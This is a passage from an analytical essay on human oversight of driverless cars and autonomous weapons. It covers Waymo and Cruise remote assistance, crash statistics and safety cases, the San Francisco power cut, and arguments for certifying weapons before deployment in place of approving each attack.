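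In both cases the person at the wheel had the physical means to prevent the crash, since pressing the brake would have been enough. What the research on vigilance calls into question is whether ordinary people can stay ready to press it, hour after hour, when the car almost never needs them to. A company that relies on a human backup should have to show that they can. (Who is liable when an approved system does the driving itself is a different question, which road law answers differently from country to country.)

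Uber made the backup's job more realistic when it resumed testing in December 2018. It put two people in each car and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. If an operator looked away for several seconds, a new camera system alerted them and sent a report to a supervisor. The operator in the driving seat still had to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

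## Remote helpers and automatic stopping in driverless cars

Uber put more people in its test cars after the Tempe crash, but robotaxi companies have since left the driver's seat empty. The car has to brake, swerve and pull over by itself, and a worker in a distant office helps when its software cannot interpret a situation.

### One request for help

In early 2026, seven companies, including the driverless lorry operator Aurora (2026), described this help in letters to US senator Edward Markey. In the clearest example, from the robotaxi company Motional, a car reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls, stops and contacts the company's centre in Las Vegas. A worker there can see the car's surroundings through its outside cameras, along with its plan for getting through. The worker can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blockage.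 The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if it judges the way to be clear.

Waymo, which has about 3,000 robotaxis in six American cities, works in much the same way. Its system passes each question to an available worker trained for that type of request, who answers within seconds on average. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get past an obstacle. The car stays in control while it waits, and Waymo says in its letter that the car usually resolves the question itself before the worker answers. The car can reject the answer. In a video that Waymo published, a car holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

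Waymo's workers do not watch particular cars between requests, so they avoid the long, idle monitoring that people do badly. But a worker who approves one proposed plan after another could develop automation bias, as could an analyst reviewing a queue of targets, and Waymo judges its workers partly on how quickly they handle requests.

### Why the car does its own braking

All this is remote assistance. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person steers and brakes, so even a short delay on the connection becomes dangerous. According to research cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a delay of only 0.3 seconds can make remote driving unsafe. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time.

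Waymo says its median one-way delay is 0.15 seconds for remote helpers in the United States and 0.25 seconds for those in the Philippines. If a helper in the Philippines were driving one of its cars at 50 km/h when a child stepped off the kerb, she would see the child a quarter of a second late, and her command to brake would take another quarter of a second to reach the car. If she took a second to react, the car would travel about 21 metres before it began to brake. Companies therefore leave split-second decisions to the car, and Waymo says it did not design remote assistance to prevent imminent collisions.

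Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to its letter, a worker can take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). At that speed, the car travels about 1.3 metres during a 0.3-second delay.

Markey's office also considers the longer delay when remote workers are in the Philippines a serious risk for remote assistance. This is less convincing, because an extra tenth of a second hardly matters when the worker needs several seconds to look at the scene and answer. A wrong answer is a bigger danger. His office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Yet all seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

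A driverless car can reject a remote helper's suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is probably much worse at rejecting a helper's wrong answer to a question that its own software could not resolve.

### When stopping is dangerous

If the connection fails or nobody answers, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition without help. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Aurora says its lorries would pull off the motorway. Motional's cars move to a safe position or stay in one, depending on the road. If its remote workers cannot get a car going again, the company may send a team to fetch it.

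A stationary car can still be a hazard. In a live motorway lane, the next vehicle may run into it. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained worker move a stopped car onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Stopping on a rail crossing could be disastrous, so a car needs to confirm there is room on the far side before it enters.

A driverless car that stops at a fire may be in no danger while it blocks the fire engine. The usual definition of a minimal risk condition concerns crash risk, so a car can meet it and still keep an ambulance from reaching a patient. UN drafters now prefer the term "mitigated risk condition", which appears in the working papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

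A human driver can usually move the car when a firefighter waves. With a driverless car, San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls so a firefighter can drive the car away. The City & County of San Francisco had already warned in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) that these substitutes were much slower than eye contact, gestures and in-person conversation.

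### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing the street against a red light. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then moved to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) beneath it and severely injuring her.

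The car had stopped because it detected a person, but it misclassified the crash as a side impact, according to Fortune (2024). KTVU's *Cruise fined $500,000 for filing false report about driverless car dragging pedestrian* (2024) reports that the car also failed to detect that she was underneath. Clearing the lane is reasonable after a side impact, but here the car would have done less harm by staying in the middle of the road.

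A driver could have got out and looked, and a remote worker could have looked through the cameras, but a remote worker can help only if the car waits. A car requests help when its software detects uncertainty, so a mistake made with high confidence doesn't trigger a request.

Waymo's cars alert a worker within about a tenth of a second of a collision, but Waymo designed them to pull over whether or not anyone confirms the crash. Waymo did not explain to Markey how its cars make sure nobody is underneath before they move. Companies could require a car that hits a person to stay still until somebody has checked. However, the car would then block traffic, and it would first have to recognise that it had hit a person.

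Cruise made matters worse by how it reported the crash. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and filed the firm's report with California's utilities regulator, which also licenses robotaxi services (Cruise, 2024). According to the report, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash. Cruise's staff planned to show officials a full video and let it "speak for itself", so they did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of that day's meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full.

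California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had not disclosed the second movement. Cruise's employees pointed out that NHTSA had received the full video within hours of their meeting. But Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

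### The San Francisco power cut

Unlike Cruise's car, which made its mistake without waiting for anyone, Waymo's cars waited too long during a power cut on 20 December 2025. The power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go.

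Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the utilities regulator. The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which also draws on fire, police and emergency dispatch records.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo's cars begin to detect dark signals |
| 2.20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation that caused the power cut and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
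| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5.32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo blocks one of their units |
| 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car needing outside help. Over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waits in heavy traffic. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

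San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent most of one 53-minute call on hold. The city believes its staff were too busy to record every incident, but it admits it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

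Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. But the car at the substation was already in the firefighters' way at 2.20 pm, so the later backlog probably doesn't explain every obstruction. It does explain how a modest shortage of workers could stop so many cars at once. To use invented figures, if each request takes 30 seconds, 70 workers can answer 140 a minute. That is enough for 3,000 cars that each ask twice an hour, or 100 requests a minute in total. If 500 of those cars then meet dark signals and each ask every two minutes, they alone send 250 requests a minute.

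Remote assistance can therefore fail in a disaster, when all the cars need help at once, even if it works well on ordinary days, when they need help at different times. The stopped cars also blocked each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that handles each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests, and a way to mark an area as having no power so that its cars there send fewer requests. In effect, one person can now answer the same request from hundreds of cars at once. This is a sensible way to reduce a backlog, but a mistake about the area would also affect hundreds of cars.

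It does not help dispatchers who can't get through on the phone. They had the same problem on 8 June 2025, when five calls to Waymo took 38 minutes without effect and the mayor had to text the company. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but would not commit to connecting its software to the fire department's "avoid the area" messages, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo also gave no figure for the staff it had added to handle surges. Starting in July 2026, a California law requires that emergency services be able to reach a person within 30 seconds. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, says regulators should demand proof that companies could cope with an earthquake.

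### What companies disclose about their remote staff

Waymo and Tesla gave Markey the following information in February and March 2026.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Workers on duty | About 70 worldwide at any time | Not disclosed |
| Location | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about half the workers abroad | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Driving licence | Required, but workers in the Philippines hold a licence valid there | US licence for at least three years |
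| Training | Lectures, simulations of real events, supervised live work and a test for each type of request, with recertification every six months | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, simulated cases and an assessment by a team leader |
| Authority | Advise the car; a US team can also move a stopped car at 2 mph | Advise the car, change its path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |
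| How often cars ask for help | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Waymo has about 43 cars for each worker on duty, calculated from its own figures. Each worker handles only the types of request they have passed a test for, so that average doesn't show how many could answer a particular type in a busy city on a Saturday evening. Collisions and other complex emergencies go only to a specialist team in the United States.

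Markey's office objects that half of Waymo's remote workers don't need an American licence. This objection seems stronger than the one about delay, because a worker has to know, for example, what American drivers must do when a school bus stops. But his office had no evidence about which licence the worker in the school bus case held.

In 2025 Waymo also had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance. Waymo says the auditors confirmed that its practices followed the industry's guidelines and that its staff assisted the cars rather than driving them. But the audit came before the power cut, and following the guidelines under normal conditions does not prove that a company has enough staff for a disaster.

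Markey did not ask Chinese robotaxi operators. Waymo claimed in its letter that some Chinese and American companies use remote driving, but Waymo is a competitor, and its claim is much less useful than information on staffing, training and authority from the Chinese companies themselves.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote workers step in. Waymo also withheld its operating manuals, incident logs and official ratio of workers to cars, calling them confidential business information. It had at first said the number of stops during the power cut was confidential too, but published it three weeks later. SFMTA still wants to know where the stops happened and how long each lasted, so the city can plan for the next emergency.

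Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026, but it did not give the total number of interactions. Without that total, nobody outside the company can tell whether its cars now request help less often or just for different reasons. Even a falling total would be hard to interpret, because a car would send fewer requests if it handled more situations well or if it failed to detect when it needed help. Regulators would need to see both the number of requests and the mistakes that cars made without requesting help.

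## The case for driverless cars within tested limits

Robotaxis have held up ambulances and overwhelmed their remote helpers, but those failures do not settle whether every car needs a person at the wheel. If a car that drives itself on certain streets injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do there, a law that requires a human driver will probably lead to more injuries.

If a person drives, the more dangerous driver is in charge. A person who only supervises may catch some of the car's mistakes, but paying her raises fares, so more people drive themselves instead. Most drivers in Victor's test-track study avoided the obstacle, so a supervisor can help, but they had been in the car for only half an hour. Waymo's cars have about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, so a supervisor who rode 50,000 miles a year would see one roughly every 30 years.

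This argument applies only where we have good evidence that the car drives better alone. After California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, the company planned to keep testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*.

### A safety case for closed lanes

New UN rules for automated cars require a safety case, a structured argument that a car is safe enough. Waymo's safety case starts from the claim that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. Waymo says it breaks this claim down by hazard, sets criteria for accepting each hazard, and tests every new version of its software and hardware against those criteria.

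An invented claim about roadworks shows how the parts fit together.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the freeways where it operates, the car never enters a lane that workers have closed |
| Argument | Workers mark closures with cones, signs or vehicles; the car detects these early enough to change lanes, or else stops before the closure |
| Evidence | Simulated closures with missing cones or heavy rain, closures built on a test track, and drives past real ones with a person at the wheel |
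| Monitoring after release | The company reviews every approach to a closure and suspends freeway trips after a single incursion |

A reviewer can challenge any of these parts. She might ask about a police car that slows traffic by driving in front of it, which restricts a road without any cones. If the argument leaves that case out, thousands of successful tests with cones do not make up for the omission. Companies need monitoring because nobody can list every such case beforehand.

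Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do what this claim requires. They began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. The company stopped freeway trips in May 2026 after some cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled 3,800 cars in June and resumed freeway trips in July (Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it on 11 November (The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in other states too.

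The company says that none of these incidents caused a collision or an injury. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which describes the filing for a later recall, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Under the rule in the table, the first of these eight incidents would have ended freeway trips. Waymo had found the problem through monitoring in May, but its evidence that the summer's fix worked was apparently too weak.

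### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

A company can test a car against closed lanes as often as it likes, but evidence about deaths takes much longer to collect because deaths are rare. Suppose a car has fatal crashes at a constant rate of r per mile, each independent of the others. The chance that it drives n miles without one is e^(−rn). To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a company needs enough miles that a car with rate r would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through them without a death. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives

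n = −ln(0.05)/r

or about 3/r. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). It seemed discouraging then, because 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed more than 12 years.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had driven about 50 million of those miles since the company's previous report, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

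But the formula assumes that nobody has died, and at least one person has. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road, and died after a passing car hit him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Few people would blame the Waymo, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver did nothing wrong. With exactly one death, the condition becomes e^(−rn)(1 + rn) = 0.05, which raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. With two deaths it is about 578 million.

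The distance needed also depends on the human death rate, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At 1.4, the distance needed with one death falls to about 339 million miles, which Waymo had not reached by June. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, whereas Waymo had driven mostly on city streets. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

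### Waymo's record up to June 2026

Injuries are common enough to compare between driverless cars and human drivers. Waymo publishes its crash rates beside a "benchmark", an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places. The figures cover Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
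|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

These intervals come from a simple Poisson calculation on the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures, and they assume the benchmark is exact. The interval for serious injuries is wide because it depends on only three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once a police report classifies it that way, and it records crashes with missing reports as "unknown", so the true number could be a little higher.

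The benchmark starts with police crash records and mileage for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's analysts then give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because human crash rates vary widely by place. In San Francisco the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the figure for Phoenix.

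The injury crash rate for human drivers also includes an upward correction, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. That correction is a national estimate and may not fit these cities. Without it, the human rate would fall to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

The reduction varies by type of crash.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
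|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |

Rear-end crashes have fallen least, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. In the single-author preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) analysed federal reports from all American operators between 2021 and 2024. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars hit them. Jang found no sign in the data that driverless cars cause such crashes by braking abruptly.

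*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed version of Waymo's comparison. It covers 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction in crash rates at intersections. Waymo says it has kept the same methods since, but its later figures have not been peer-reviewed.

### Objections to the comparison

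The most obvious objection is that Waymo is assessing its own safety. The crash data come from reports that federal law requires, and other researchers can download the data and repeat the analysis. That offers some protection, although a company can file a false report, as Cruise did.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) offers a better check. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares Waymo with human drivers between 2021 and 2024. IIHS researchers discarded about a quarter of the operators' crash reports, such as duplicates and crashes off public roads. They then read the rest and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

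The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because it covers only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average human rate in the study, drivers would have about two crashes over that distance. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, so its advantage there may be much larger for crashes that injure people than for those that only damage property.

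The study still uses Waymo's mileage and the operators' own descriptions of crashes, and Jang found that these descriptions often omit important facts. A language model that sorted the crashes by description classed 18% of those with an opened airbag as too minor to report because the text never mentioned the airbag. Similar omissions could have made IIHS's count too low. But human drivers would have had about 200 reportable crashes over the same distance, so the researchers would have had to miss well over 100 for there to be no real difference.

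Critics also point out that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results as 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models. Emergency braking mainly prevents a car from running into the one ahead, whereas Waymo's largest gain is at intersections. These findings answer the objection about old cars but not the one about drivers, since sober, attentive people may be much safer than average. Waymo cannot compare its crash rate with theirs because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

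An empty car also has nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. Even if half of Waymo's miles everywhere were empty and every injury crash happened in the other half, the rate for that half would be 1.34 per million miles, still 64% below the benchmark.

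Software updates are a harder problem because Waymo adds together miles from every version of its software, so a long good record is weaker evidence about the version it installed last week. The company answers that recent miles make up most of the total and that it tests each version before release. At 50 million miles a quarter, its present rate would produce about 34 injury crashes, and a version that doubled the rate would produce about 67. Analysts would notice that increase, but only after three months and dozens of extra crashes, and they might need years to notice an increase in deaths.

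Waymo's cars drive only on city streets that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmark comes from the same counties, so easier roads probably do not explain the result. But the benchmark does not adjust for time of day or for snow, which is rare in all five cities. Waymo also leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too little on them, so the 82% reduction in injury crashes is not evidence that its freeway service is safe.

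### Mistakes that crash rates miss

According to Infobae, Carnegie Mellon safety expert Philip Koopman thinks a company's total figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. The San Francisco power cut supports his view. If a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, Waymo's crash rate would not include the delay, even if the patient died.

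Federal investigators are also looking into Waymo's repeated violations of school bus laws. In most American states, drivers must stop for a bus that is letting children off, because a child may run across the road. A car can pass many buses illegally before it hits anyone, so a low crash rate is weak evidence that this danger is under control. The same is true of closed lanes, where a regulator who waited for injuries would have left Waymo on the freeways until a car hit a road worker.

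Other mistakes do cause crashes. According to AutoSpies' account of a second recall, a Waymo stopped in May 2026 when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car drove on and hit another vehicle. The two November recalls each covered 4,488 vehicles. Waymo fixed the hand-signal fault with a software update and dealt with the closed-lane problem by keeping its cars off freeways.

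Some of the crash figures that alarm people are less serious than they sound. Infobae gives a federal count of 797 Waymo crashes in six months, but the reporting rules cover almost any contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars, but its crash rate per mile fell (Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026)).

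No other American operator has comparable evidence. Zoox and Tesla also claim to be safer than human drivers, but Waymo is the only major robotaxi company that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars and 10 involving Zoox's but couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company. Jang's method doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix of crashes, but it can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do. The case for removing the driver therefore applies only to Waymo on city streets. David Harkey, the head of IIHS, considers the federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

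### Whether people should still drive

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued in *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017) that selling driverless cars is wrong as long as human drivers are safer. Once the cars pose less risk to other people than human drivers do, they argued, driving yourself becomes hard to justify and the law should forbid it. They thought a human driver would then be morally like a robot that drives as if drunk.

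Their comparison with drunk driving is a good one in that both drivers endanger other people for their own convenience. A motorist who drives when a safer car could drive her exposes pedestrians to a risk that doesn't benefit them. Waymo's 93% reduction in pedestrian injuries suggests that the difference in risk could be large.

But the conclusion doesn't follow just because driverless cars are safer on average. A drunk driver is more dangerous than she would be sober, whereas a careful motorist may already be far safer than the average that Waymo beats. She also needs a real alternative, and most towns have no robotaxis. Societies also accept some avoidable danger for the sake of freedom, for example by letting people keep driving older cars with worse brakes. Sparrow and Howard's argument would be strong in a city where driverless cars were cheap, available to everyone and clearly safer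 than careful drivers. For now, it is a better argument against requiring a human driver in a car that drives well without one.

The first half of their argument is also open to dispute. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study which found that releasing cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers usually prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. Sparrow and Howard could accept that result, since even slightly safer cars meet their condition. The study does not support releasing cars that are still worse than human drivers in the hope that practice will improve them.

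### Trolley problems and real crashes

Much of the popular debate about the ethics of driverless cars instead concerns whom a car should kill when it cannot save everyone. In the philosophers' trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. On the Moral Machine, a website built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, visitors decided which of two groups a car with failed brakes should kill. Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed nearly 40 million of these decisions, from 233 countries and territories, in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). People generally preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

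The survey describes what its volunteers thought about imaginary cases that real cars hardly ever face. The volunteers knew everybody's age and exactly who would die, while a real car has to work from a rough estimate of what is ahead and a range of possible outcomes. In Tempe, Uber's system kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg between vehicle and bicycle. A car with enough control to choose whom to hit can usually brake instead, and braking in its lane is also more predictable for everyone nearby.

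In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev, the car was travelling at about 17 mph, and Waymo says it had braked to about 6 mph when it struck the child. At 6 mph it had about an eighth of the energy it had at 17. The important choices were how fast to drive past a school and how soon to brake for a child who might step out. The engineers who set those speeds and margins also decide how to divide risk between people. For example, a car that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to oncoming traffic. The Moral Machine did not cover such choices, which resemble a trolley problem spread over millions of trips, but with small risks instead of certain deaths.

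Germany's transport ministry appointed an ethics commission on automated driving, which published 20 rules in 2017. The commission ruled that when a crash is unavoidable, a car must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. This prohibits programming cars to follow the preference of Moral Machine participants for saving the young, however many people share it. The commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but it forbade offsetting one victim against another. It also held that engineers cannot reduce genuine dilemmas between lives to a standard rule in advance.

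The ban on using personal traits has few practical drawbacks, since a car that brakes as early as it can doesn't need to estimate anyone's age. Engineers still have to account for some differences between people. A child at the kerb is more likely than an adult to run into the road, so a car should slow down more for her. Using age to predict movement reduces everyone's risk, and is different from using it to choose whom to hit.

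### Who bears the remaining risk

The commission also required approved systems to cause less harm overall than human drivers do, and said that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people. These requirements can conflict. Suppose driverless cars on freeways saved ten motorists a year but killed two road workers whom human drivers would have avoided. Eight fewer people would die, but the workers' families could fairly complain that the workers had been sacrificed for other people's safer and quicker trips.

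A defender of the cars can reply that human drivers also kill people who never agreed to the risk, and that the ten motorists would die if humans stayed at the wheel. This is a serious reply if the only options are to allow the cars everywhere or not at all, but a company can usually change where its cars drive. California barred Waymo from freeways but let it continue on city streets, where the evidence for its safety is strong. The road workers no longer face the danger, and passengers in San Francisco keep most of the benefit, though their trips are slower.

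Companies could also make separate safety claims for the people most exposed to a particular risk. Waymo already reports separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and its cars injure all three groups less often than human drivers do. No comparable rates exist for road workers or children getting off school buses, so claims about their safety have to rely on tests and counts of near misses. Regulators therefore have good reason to act on a handful of incidents involving these groups, even when nobody got hurt.

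## Whether weapons can be validated as cars are

Defenders of autonomous weapons reason much as defenders of driverless cars do. They argue that if a weapon would attack fewer civilians than human soldiers would in the same place, requiring a person to approve each attack will lead to more civilian deaths.

### Why an army might let a weapon fire alone

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the humanitarian argument in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Soldiers sometimes kill civilians because they are frightened, exhausted or enraged by the death of a friend. A machine has none of these feelings, and it doesn't need to fire first to save itself. When a car speeds towards a checkpoint, a soldier has seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber or a father taking a sick child to hospital, and may die if he waits. A robot can wait, because the army loses only a robot if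 the driver is a bomber.

Arkin compares machines with how soldiers actually behave rather than how the law requires them to behave. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. He argues that robots could eventually behave better than people do, though he doesn't claim they would be perfect. His design includes an "ethical governor", software that blocks any shot that would break the programmed rules. But the governor can enforce a rule against firing on ambulances only if the sensors recognise them.

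The military arguments start with speed. Suppose 100 attack drones fly towards a base at 40 metres a second, and its radar detects them 4 kilometres away. They arrive in 100 seconds. An operator who needs five seconds to approve each shot can approve 20 of them. Five operators could in theory approve all 100 shots, but they would have too little time if the drones flew twice as fast or the radar detected them late, and even less against fast missiles.

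Approval from a distance also depends on a radio link, so an enemy with a good jammer can disable every weapon that needs remote approval. A weapon that can finish its task alone keeps working, and its operators don't have to send signals that give away their position. Machines can also protect soldiers, many of them conscripts, by going in their place. Remotely controlled machines already provide much of this protection, so autonomy adds to it mainly where the link fails or there are too few people to steer the machines.

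These arguments support different weapons. Arkin's robot is safer for civilians because it can wait before firing, whereas a gun defending a base against drones is useful because it fires quickly. An army that buys autonomous weapons for their speed can't assume that they will also wait when waiting would be safer for civilians.

### Certification in place of approval

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". The decisive human check would take place before deployment instead of during an attack. People would have to prove, through rigorous testing, that a weapon identifies targets better than humans do. She argued that people identify targets poorly under pressure, so a person at the trigger may add little protection.

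Cummings would base the amount of human involvement on who performs better, whereas Liu and Xu would base it on the risk of the task. Liu and Xu would let AI decide alone in low-risk tasks, but in high-risk ones, such as the use of autonomous weapons, AI would only support a human who makes the final decision.

Performance seems the better test if the aim is to protect civilians, but comparing the weapon with a soldier is not quite enough. Suppose a weapon wrongly targets 1% of the civilian vehicles it sees, and a soldier working alone would wrongly target 3%. Adding the soldier could still help, because if she stopped half of the weapon's wrongful attacks, the rate would fall to 0.5%. A fair trial would therefore compare soldiers alone, the weapon alone, and the weapon with a soldier who approves each shot. Testers could show all three the same sensor recordings of vehicles they have already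 identified, under realistic time pressure, and count both wrongful attacks and missed targets.

A certified weapon would still need the officer who activates it. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that people can exercise judgement over a military AI system only if they understand its operating boundaries, which takes testing and training. For example, an officer who doesn't know that testers never tried the weapon in snow may activate it in a blizzard.

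### How the evidence for weapons differs from the evidence for cars

Certifying an autonomous weapon would require the kind of evidence Waymo has collected on city streets. Weapons differ from cars in several ways that make such evidence harder to get or less useful.

| | Driverless cars | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Accidental, so every injury counts against the car | Intended, so somebody must judge which deaths were wrongful |
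| Deception | Road users rarely try to fool the sensors | The enemy hides, builds decoys and fakes signals |
| Human baseline | Crashes per mile, from police and mileage records | No comparable public rate of wrongful attacks by soldiers |
| Routine use | Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter | Long periods without an attack, then heavy use in a war |
| Public incident data | US operators must report crashes | Militaries keep most failures secret |
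| Consent | Passengers choose to ride, and other residents can press their own government for limits | Civilians near a target have no say in the attacker's standards |
| Recall | A company can update or ground its whole fleet | An army can stop launches, but perhaps not a weapon in flight, and withdrawal may leave troops exposed |

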